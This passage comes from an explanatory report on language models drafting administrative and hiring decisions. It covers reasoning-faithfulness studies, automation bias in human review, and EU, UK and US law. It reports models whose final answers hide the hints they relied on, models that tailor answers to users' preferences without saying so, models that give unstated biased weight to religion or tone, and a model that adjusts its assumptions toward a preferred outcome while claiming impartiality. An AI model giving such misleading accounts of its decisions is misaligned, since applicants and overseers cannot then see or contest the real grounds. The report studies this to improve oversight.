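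Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose developers publish the weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed an answer, the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure, but Young's hints were more explicit, the scoring was more generous, and the supplier may have updated the model. The scoring method alone can change the result a great deal. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the acknowledgement rate for the same answers was 53.9% under one method and 97.3% under another.

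Young's most useful comparison for casework is between the reasoning and the final answer shown to the user. The table shows how often each contained words referring to the hint.

| Model | In the reasoning | In the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
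| Average of all 12 models | 87.5% | 28.6% |

Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but they may leave it out only because a final answer is short and written to support its conclusion. The figures are also approximate, since a keyword search can't distinguish relying on the hint from merely mentioning it. But an applicant normally sees only the final answer, so an agency that tests only the reasoning could greatly overestimate how much its letters disclose.

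### Influences inside a case file

Something that influences a real decision is more likely to be buried in a document than stated in the question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models, including large ones from 2026. Each model received signs of a user's preferences, such as political leanings, either in the user's message or in a document retrieved by a software tool. Some prompts summarised the preference, while others contained only raw emails or notes from which the model had to infer it.

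When an answer matched the preference, every model was less likely to state that it had decided to tailor the answer if the signs of that preference came from a retrieved document. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also disclosed tailoring less often when it had to infer the preference. A model that drafts decisions and has access to an officer's emails could therefore adapt to her known strictness without disclosing it.

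Some of the matches were probably coincidences, because a model that ignored the signs and always took one of the two sides would match half the time. Coincidences could also explain part of the gap in disclosure if retrieved documents influenced the answers less than the user's message did. Telling models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for only seven of them, sometimes by worsening disclosure of signs in the user's message.

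Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for undisclosed influences on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They had a language model suggest factors that might matter, made paired versions of each application differing in that factor, and tested whether the difference changed the decisions of seven other models. They reported a factor only if its effect was statistically significant and it was cited in the reasoning for at most 30% of the pairs that received different decisions.

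Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the grounds that his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

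Arcuschin and colleagues point out that a factor a model leaves unmentioned may be legitimate. A model can also mention a factor and still be improperly influenced by it. Grok 4.1 Fast often named an applicant's likely ethnicity and called it irrelevant to the loan, which the researchers counted as disclosure.

A model's stated intention to be fair is also weak evidence that its decision was fair. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to estimate a figure, and one side of a threshold was the "bad" side. The model frequently produced an estimate on that side and then revised its assumptions until the estimate fell on the other. Its full reasoning almost always included an intention to be unbiased. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8's stated reasoning is a good reflection of its subsequent behaviour. This is compatible with the paper's finding, because someone can use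 the reasoning to predict what a model will do without learning why it does it.

### When an authority may rely on drafted reasons

One argument in administrative law is that whether a model's reasons can be relied on depends on who decides. The model's text cannot fulfil the duty to give reasons if its decision is issued without meaningful human involvement, which means review by a person who examines the case and has the authority and ability to change the result. The duty exists so that people can understand how an authority reached a decision and assess whether it was lawful. The model's text doesn't show which factors influenced its decision or how much, though it may read like an explanation.

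If an official checks a model's draft against the file and the law and agrees with it, she adopts its reasons as her own. On this view, the model made the decision faster but isn't the reason for it, so nobody needs to know how the model works. An acknowledged weakness of this argument is that it's tempting to sign a persuasive draft without checking it, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the official checked. Some legal scholars would exclude generated justifications from administrative decisions, because a plausible imitation of the reasons for past decisions doesn't identify the grounds for the current one.

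The argument seems too strict when the rule is clear and the facts are agreed. Suppose everyone in the disability appeal accepts that the man received the decision on 2 April. The letter says that his appeal was in time because it arrived on 14 April, 12 days into a 28-day limit. Anyone can check the subtraction, and the law allows only one result, so a faithful account of the model's internal process would add almost nothing.

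An agency could also have the model write the rule and dates as a short program, and use its output as the decision. The calculation would then faithfully explain the result. Young notes that this method works for structured problems but not for open-ended ones. It also doesn't protect the man if the model enters the wrong date.

Suppose a council may make hardship payments when it considers them reasonable. A woman with £900 in savings asks for £600 to replace a broken cooker and repair the wiring. The model could draft a refusal on the grounds that her savings would cover the cost, or an approval on the grounds that she needs those savings for emergencies. Both drafts would be accurate, and an official could honestly adopt either.

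This is a harder problem for the argument about adoption. Suppose 1,000 people apply in formal English and 1,000 people with equally good claims apply in informal English. The model recommends paying 600 of the first group and 560 of the second. If officials sign every draft because its reasons are acceptable, the informal applicants receive 40 fewer payments, and none of the letters mentions tone. Adoption works better if the official forms a view before reading the draft, or compares the draft with the best case for the opposite result.

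### Officials rationalise too

A caseworker may refuse an applicant because she dislikes his manner but give his savings as the reason, perhaps without realising what swayed her. Courts can't inspect her thoughts, so they mostly check whether her reasons fit the evidence and the law. It would be odd to reject a model's letter because the reasons it gives aren't what led to the decision, when nobody applies that test to the caseworker's letter.

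A stated reason can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its decision, as long as someone can check it against the file. Barez and colleagues cite a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model partly used stored patterns for adding numbers of about that size, but its explanation described adding the digits and carrying the one. The explanation was unfaithful, but anyone could use it to confirm that the answer is 95. Similarly, a decision letter that states the date, the rule and the evidence lets the applicant correct a mistake, whatever happened inside the model.

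But checking a letter against the file can't reveal discrimination if the stated facts are true and the model weighs them differently for different people. The letter may also mislead an applicant about what to change. If the woman spends her savings on the cooker and later applies for help with a boiler, she may be refused again because the real reason was the tone of her letter. In the grants case, lawyers could at least question officials about the one-line reasons in their spreadsheet. A model can answer questions too, but its answers are also generated text and may be no more reliable than the letter.

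Models do have one advantage over officials. An agency can run the same file through a model again with one detail changed, but it can't make an officer forget a case and decide it again.

### Checking the reasons

The easiest check is to require a quotation and page number for every fact the decision relies on. Ordinary software can then confirm that the words appear in the file, which catches invented evidence. This check doesn't show that the passage supports the conclusion and, as with summaries, it won't reveal an omission. Asking the model for the strongest passage against the decision might help, though it can miss that too.

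Staff can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites and rerunning the case several times. Suppose a model says it refused a hardship payment because the applicant had £900 in savings. If it refuses in ten out of ten runs with savings of £900 and in nine out of ten with £90, the savings probably weren't decisive, and the official should find out what was. Two facts may each have been enough for a refusal, so staff should also try changing facts together.

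Staff should change details in a file that the letter doesn't mention, such as a name or the tone, but testing one file will rarely reveal a gap of 3 or 4 percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues used between 766 and 2,500 files for each factor. Their method found 34 of the 40 secret biases they gave a model, but it can find only the factors that someone thinks to test. The edits also need checking. The researchers dropped 42% of the suggested factors, largely because the edits changed something else.

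All of this requires a record of what the model received. For each case, the agency should log the exact prompt and documents, the model version and settings, the time, the full output and any changes an official made. Young kept a similar log, but it couldn't show whether the supplier had updated DeepSeek-R1 since the earlier test. The agency should also note whether it received the model's full reasoning or only a summary. In *Value Leakage*, the full reasoning was three to four times as long as the summaries, some of which left out the model's stated intention to be unbiased.

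## Does a human reviewer catch the model's mistakes?

Many organisations rely on a human reviewer to notice the model's mistakes. Utah relies on physicians in the first phase of its prescription pilot, and American insurers rely on human reviewers for refusals. A log of the changes an official made doesn't show which mistakes she missed.

Reviewers may accept a system's suggestion without adequate scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias, and so sign a wrong answer or miss a problem the system did not flag. They may also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because they distrust software or prefer their first impression. Warning reviewers against one mistake can easily lead them to make more of the other.

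To avoid both, a reviewer needs time, independent information and authority. The officer with the late housing benefit claim needs enough time to read to page 31. She needs the file itself, because the summary omits the phone call. She also needs the power to allow the appeal without being overruled. The acting chair of the humanities endowment had legal authority over its grants, but two men from another body overruled his objections.

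### Choosing among equally good candidates

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct a biased hiring assistant. The study analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth had experience in a different occupation. The first round had no recommendations. In later rounds, a simulated AI system recommended candidates with or without a racial preference.

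The table gives the estimated probability that a participant chose more White than non-White candidates.

| Whom the system recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| One White and one non-White candidate | 49% | 54% |
| Both White candidates only | 90% | 85% |
| Both non-White candidates only | 9% | 14% |

The researchers also tested a milder bias, based on the preferences of real language models, and participants favoured White candidates at about the same rate as the system did. Even participants who rated the system's recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to prefer White candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-White ones.

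Because the four candidates were equally good, no single choice among them was wrong, and participants could not have learned from the résumés that the system was biased. A recruiter who sees one shortlist at a time is in much the same position. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people don't remove a bias that can be detected only by counting across many cases. It provides only weak evidence about whether they would accept a clearly worse candidate.

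Participants chose the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%), although the system never recommended him. The researchers excluded those rounds, so the table leaves out the most careless decisions. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, and no real job depended on their choices.

### Doctors given wrong advice

When a case has a right answer, a reviewer can in principle tell that the model got it wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from mid-2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. Consulting GPT-4o's recommendations was optional, and about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers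 Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

The physicians who received flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If they did as well as the others on those three, they got about 62% right on the cases with flawed advice.

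Every physician in the trial had access to the model, so part of the gap may be due to good advice helping the control group. Testing whether bad advice is worse than none requires a comparison with people who receive no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Wrong recommendations reduced their accuracy significantly below the no-advice baseline.

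A doctor who agrees with a model's wrong diagnosis might have reached it without the model. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians gave the model's wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%) when they saw it and in 19 of 47 (40%) when they did not. This difference could be due to chance. Reviewers are least useful in cases that mislead both doctors and models.

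Experience helps reviewers catch mistakes, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study, without a language model, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Accuracy fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. People who review a fairly accurate language model also see long runs of correct answers, which may build trust in the same way.

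Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggled to learn from an AI system's mistakes. The system had wrongly classified fictitious patients as either more or less sensitive to a treatment. The physicians treated a series of these patients and saw results showing that the two groups responded equally. Reviewers in casework usually get much poorer feedback.

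Biro and colleagues studied a task closer to checking a decision letter. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four contained an error, such as a false statement or a harmful omission. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, so 25% to 35% caught them. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits, and 75% considered the drafts safe.

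Review works much better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that the reviewer can compare the note with independent information, such as a recording or her own memory of the conversation.

Another encouraging result comes from a real clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes, and found no systematic difference between their notes and those of doctors without the chatbot. The doctors who had the assessments may have read them and thought for themselves, but the result would look the same if they had ignored them.

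### Good advice left unused

Reviewers can make mistakes by ignoring a model when it is right. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of a group of 50 physicians access to a language model alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

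Some of those physicians may have read and rejected a good answer, while others may never have received one, because they had to write their own prompts and many had little practice. The Kenyan clinics are a clearer case of unused advice, because the clinical officers received the red alerts automatically but fully followed only about a fifth of those that experts reviewed.

The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, is hard to interpret. A rate of 1% could mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is checking, and a rate of 20% could mean that reviewers are careful or just stubborn. An agency can tell which explanation is correct only by looking at cases where it knows the right answer.

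### People, models and the two together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI system, and the two together performed. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

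People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). For tasks of choosing among set options, that gap was 0.27. In over 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the system was better, adding a person made the results worse than the system's own (g = −0.54). One research team used the same design for two tasks that illustrate this:

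| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust themselves. This is a problem for anyone who relies on human review, because organisations have most reason to use a model on tasks where it outperforms their staff, and giving staff the final say on those tasks tended to lower accuracy.

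Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to hope that the loss was disappearing.

The evidence on newer systems does not support that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the category that includes language models, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results included the performance of the AI system alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

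The experiments cover very different tasks and measure speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, so −0.35 can't be used to predict results in a benefits office. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the 2026 result is hard to dismiss because it is in the same direction as the earlier one and comes from an almost entirely different set of studies.

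Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled a different part of the task. For example, an agency could have a model extract the dates from a late appeal and an officer decide whether there was good cause, instead of having both answer the whole question. This finding is exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways. The 2024 analysis had only three such experiments and found no significant benefit.

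### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a model gets 8% of cases wrong. Reviewers catch 30% of its errors, roughly the share Biro's physicians caught, but wrongly overturn 2% of its correct answers. In 1,000 cases, the model makes 80 errors, and the reviewers fix 24 of them and leave 56. They also overturn about 18 of the 920 correct answers. That makes about 74 errors, or 7.4%, so reviewing all 1,000 cases reduces the total by about six.

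More generally, let e be the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and w the share of its correct answers that they wrongly overturn. Then

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w.

Review reduces the number of errors only if e is greater than w/(c + w), which is 6.25% for these reviewers. The table shows the results when the same reviewers check three different models.

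| Model's error rate | Errors fixed, per 1,000 cases | Errors added | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 48 | 17 | 12.9% |
| 8% | 24 | 18 | 7.4% |
| 4% | 12 | 19 | 4.7% |

If the supplier cuts the model's error rate to 4%, the reviewers add more errors than they fix, even though they are no worse at reviewing than before. An agency that tested its review process on an early model could miss this.

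Giving every error equal weight can also undervalue review. If the 24 fixed errors would have stopped people's only income, and the 18 added ones overpay people slightly, the review is well worth having. The reverse is also possible, so the agency needs to know which errors its reviewers catch as well as how many.

Reviewers also need enough time to catch mistakes. Five reviewers who each work seven hours a day can spend 2.1 minutes on each of 1,000 daily recommendations. In the Home Office pilot, decision-makers spent about 49 minutes reviewing an asylum transcript, even with a summary. At that pace, the five reviewers could check about 43 cases a day. In two minutes, a reviewer can check little more than whether a recommendation sounds sensible, which is weak evidence that it is right.

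Careful review can use up the time that the model saves. *For the record* reports that editing a draft clinical note took an average of 4.5 minutes in simulations, more than twice the 2.1 minutes available here. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research suggesting that doctors may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than writing their own.

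### Can a reviewer make a faulty system look safe?

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human review can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't. They accept wrong outputs, and when they override the algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

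Second, he argues that the requirement lets the agency use a faulty system that no one would allow to decide alone, because a person signs each decision. The signature gives the public a false sense of security. It also lets the agency and the supplier blame the reviewer for missing a mistake, though she may have had little chance to catch it. In Hindi (2025), in *Green*, he observes that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

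Green would shift the burden to institutions by requiring an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that the proposed form of human review works. The public could then examine the justification, and adoption would need democratic approval.

The best reply is that weak review should be compared with no review. Reviewers who catch 30% of errors still spare some people a wrong decision, and an applicant can ask a named officer to explain the decision or consider a new document. Agencies would not stop using algorithms if the review requirement were dropped. Most of the experiments also give reviewers little time and no information beyond what the system has, so they may be better evidence for improving those conditions than for giving up on reviewers. Institutional approval can become a formality too, and an approval board could legitimise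 a bad system more thoroughly than any individual reviewer.

This reply justifies keeping reviewers but not treating their presence as proof of safety. It holds only if reviewers prevent more harm than they cause, and the arithmetic shows that this depends on rates an agency has to measure. Green's demand for evidence before adoption still applies, and an agency could meet it while keeping all its reviewers.

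### Remedies and their costs

The most direct evidence for a remedy comes from a trial of warning signals, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In it, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average of three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

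The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. It may also overstate how well the light would work in practice, because the researchers inserted the errors and other models could probably recognise them. Other models often share a model's natural errors, and the light could then be green in the cases where a warning matters most.

The evidence for five other remedies is less direct:

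| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer decides before seeing the advice | Signs that drafts shape doctors' replies | Most of the time the model would save |
| Planted test cases | Reveal missed errors, but may not prevent them | Writing realistic cases and reviewing them |
| Random audits of automatic approvals | Sound for estimating error rates | Full review of many correct decisions |
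| Evidence shown without a verdict | Mixed results for explanations and lists | Slower decisions |
| Limits on caseload | Plausible, but time alone is not enough | More staff or longer queues |

A reviewer who records her own answer first can't anchor on the model's. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* reports that doctors' unaided replies differed significantly in content from both the model's drafts and the replies doctors wrote with its help. An agency could use this method on a random tenth of cases, which would cost much less than using it on all of them and would show how much the model's advice changes decisions in the rest. The method won't catch mistakes that the reviewer and the model both make, as in the 19 consultations above.

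Planted cases should include correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, so that the agency can also measure how often reviewers wrongly overturn the model's recommendations. The agency needs many planted cases, because if reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 40%. Staff must also make sure that no planted case leads to a real payment or letter.

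Audits matter most where software approves cases that nobody reads. Suppose 2% of 9,000 automatic approvals are wrong. A full review of 300 chosen at random would find about six of the 180 errors. Most of the errors would go uncorrected, but the auditor could estimate the error rate and look for the cause. The auditor should have the original file rather than the model's summary of it.

Showing reviewers more than a bare answer has not reliably helped. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that physicians followed wrong diagnoses 25% to 31% of the time with plain output, but 63% to 80% of the time with a list of possible diagnoses. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an earlier study in which clinicians given systematically biased AI predictions were 61.7% accurate. Adding explanations raised their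 accuracy to 63.9%, which was not a significant improvement. These designs still gave the reader one or more answers. A page of quotations with no answer might work better, but whoever or whatever selects the quotations can still leave out relevant passages.

A caseload limit addresses the most obvious fault in the two-minute review, but more time helps a reviewer only if she has something independent to check and uses the time to check it. The physicians in the 2025 trial had 12.5 minutes per case, about six times as long, and the flawed advice still misled them. If the agency allowed 20 minutes per case, its five reviewers could handle 105 of the day's 1,000 recommendations. It would need about 43 more reviewers to handle them all, or a defensible way to choose the 105.

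## What does the law allow, and who answers for the decision?

Many laws on automated decisions apply only when no person was genuinely involved. An organisation that employs a reviewer may therefore avoid duties to explain a decision or let someone contest it, even when the reviewer has only two minutes per case and may do little to improve accuracy. The laws differ on how much the reviewer has to do, and as of December 2026 several of the newest have yet to take effect.

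### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

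Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities says a bank can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each refusal as a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

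The court held that calculating a probability, such as SCHUFA's score, is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on the result, even though the lender has yet to act. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, and the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases.

The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The lender couldn't explain it either, because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties now fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

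The judgment matters for any company that sells a language model's scores or rankings to employers, landlords or banks, but the court did not define how strongly a client must rely on a score. It is enough if a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases, while a recommendation that officers follow 70% of the time might not be enough. The judgment is even harder to apply to a summary, which contains no score or verdict, although leaving one phone call out of it can decide an appeal.

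The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. An organisation can therefore break it even if nobody complains, which matters when few applicants know that software rejected them.

### What the organisation has to explain

People subject to these decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. If the company claims the details are a trade secret, it must give them to the data protection authority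 or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

The court suggested that a company could tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. An organisation that uses a language model can do this by changing a fact and rerunning the case. The model's written reasons would be a weaker answer, because the court asked for the principles "actually applied" and those reasons may not reflect what produced the output.

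The EU's AI Act of 2024 also applies to decisions that are not fully automated. Its high-risk category includes systems for filtering job applications, assessing creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits or asylum claims. Suppliers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Someone harmed by a decision based on such a system's output can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an official made it.

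According to the law firm Steptoe, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An employer that buys a screening tool today must therefore comply with the GDPR, but not yet with the AI Act's rules on oversight.

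In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed rewording Article 22, partly to make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later welcomed a draft compromise among member states that dropped the change. The amendments to the AI Act and the GDPR were part of one package. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June that the two had "diverged sharply" after negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI part. Article 22 keeps its original wording for now.

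### Britain drops the general ban

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been allowed to make most significant decisions by software alone. They must give the person affected information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The ban still applies to decisions based entirely or partly on especially sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity or religion. An agency could hardly decide disability claims without health data, so to automate them fully it would need either the claimant's explicit consent, or both a legal basis for the decision and reasons of substantial public interest.

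For everyone else, protection now depends more on whether the person who receives the decision challenges it. The EU's rule requires an organisation to find an exception before it automates, while the British rule lets it go ahead and leaves the applicant to object afterwards. Many people won't object, just as few American patients appeal when an insurer refuses to pay. The argument for the change is that software can safely make many routine decisions, and that people would rather have a quick answer they can challenge than wait for a person to formally approve it.

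The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. Under the Information Commissioner's guidance on AI, reviewers should actively check a recommendation instead of routinely applying it, and should consider other relevant information. They need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

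An organisation would need records of which documents reviewers opened, how long they spent and what they changed to show this, because an organisation chart isn't enough. Even those records can mislead, since a reviewer may leave a file open without reading it. The Commissioner has made recruitment a focus of its work in 2026. Recruitment is a good place to apply the test because a manager may never open the applications that software has ranked near the bottom.

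### State rules in America

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions, so the rules depend on the state and the type of decision. California's rules are the most detailed. Its privacy regulator adopted regulations in 2025 that cover significant decisions about jobs, pay, loans, housing, education and health care. Businesses that already automate such decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. They will have to tell people before using the technology, explain on request how it affected them and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The regulations apply to larger companies and those that trade heavily in personal data, but not to government agencies.

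These duties apply only if the technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. To avoid them, a business needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is close to the British one, but more of it is written into the rules.

California has also passed a law on firing and discipline, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom to contact. The employee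 can then ask for a description of their data that the system used. The employer can't use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

The weak point is that the reviewer can corroborate the system's output with the data behind it, instead of using personnel files or interviewing witnesses. Suppose a model recommends dismissing a driver because the delivery log shows 40 late arrivals, and the log is wrong because a scanner's clock was an hour fast. A manager who only checks the log will find the same 40 late arrivals and wrongly confirm the recommendation, whereas speaking to the driver might reveal the problem with the clock.

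The law is stronger on proof, because once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This gives employers a reason to keep records of the review. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, so an employer would pay $100,000 for 200 unlawful dismissals if each counted as one violation. A court can also award punitive damages and legal fees. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. An earlier version, which CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, would have let workers sue for damages themselves.

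Some states have rules for health care. Since 1 July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to individually review any refusal based on medical necessity, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on recommendations from another source. Since January 2025, California has allowed only licensed professionals to make such refusals. Neither law stops software from approving requests. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that another new Californian law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. A doctor who signs refusals in batches, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, has hardly exercised independent judgement, but a regulator would need time records to prove it.

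Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI decisions in 2024 and then postponed it. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law that relies mainly on notice, explanations of adverse decisions and human review. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Companies that prepared for the 2024 version will have to check which of their preparations still matter.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws of this kind in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose rules his administration considers too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so these laws remain binding unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that in September 2026 Newsom criticised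 Trump for the lack of comprehensive federal regulation and promised that California would do more in the meantime.

### Blaming the software or the customer

Organisations that face a complaint about an automated decision sometimes argue that the software was responsible. The best-known attempt is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, although another page on the site gave the correct rule. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

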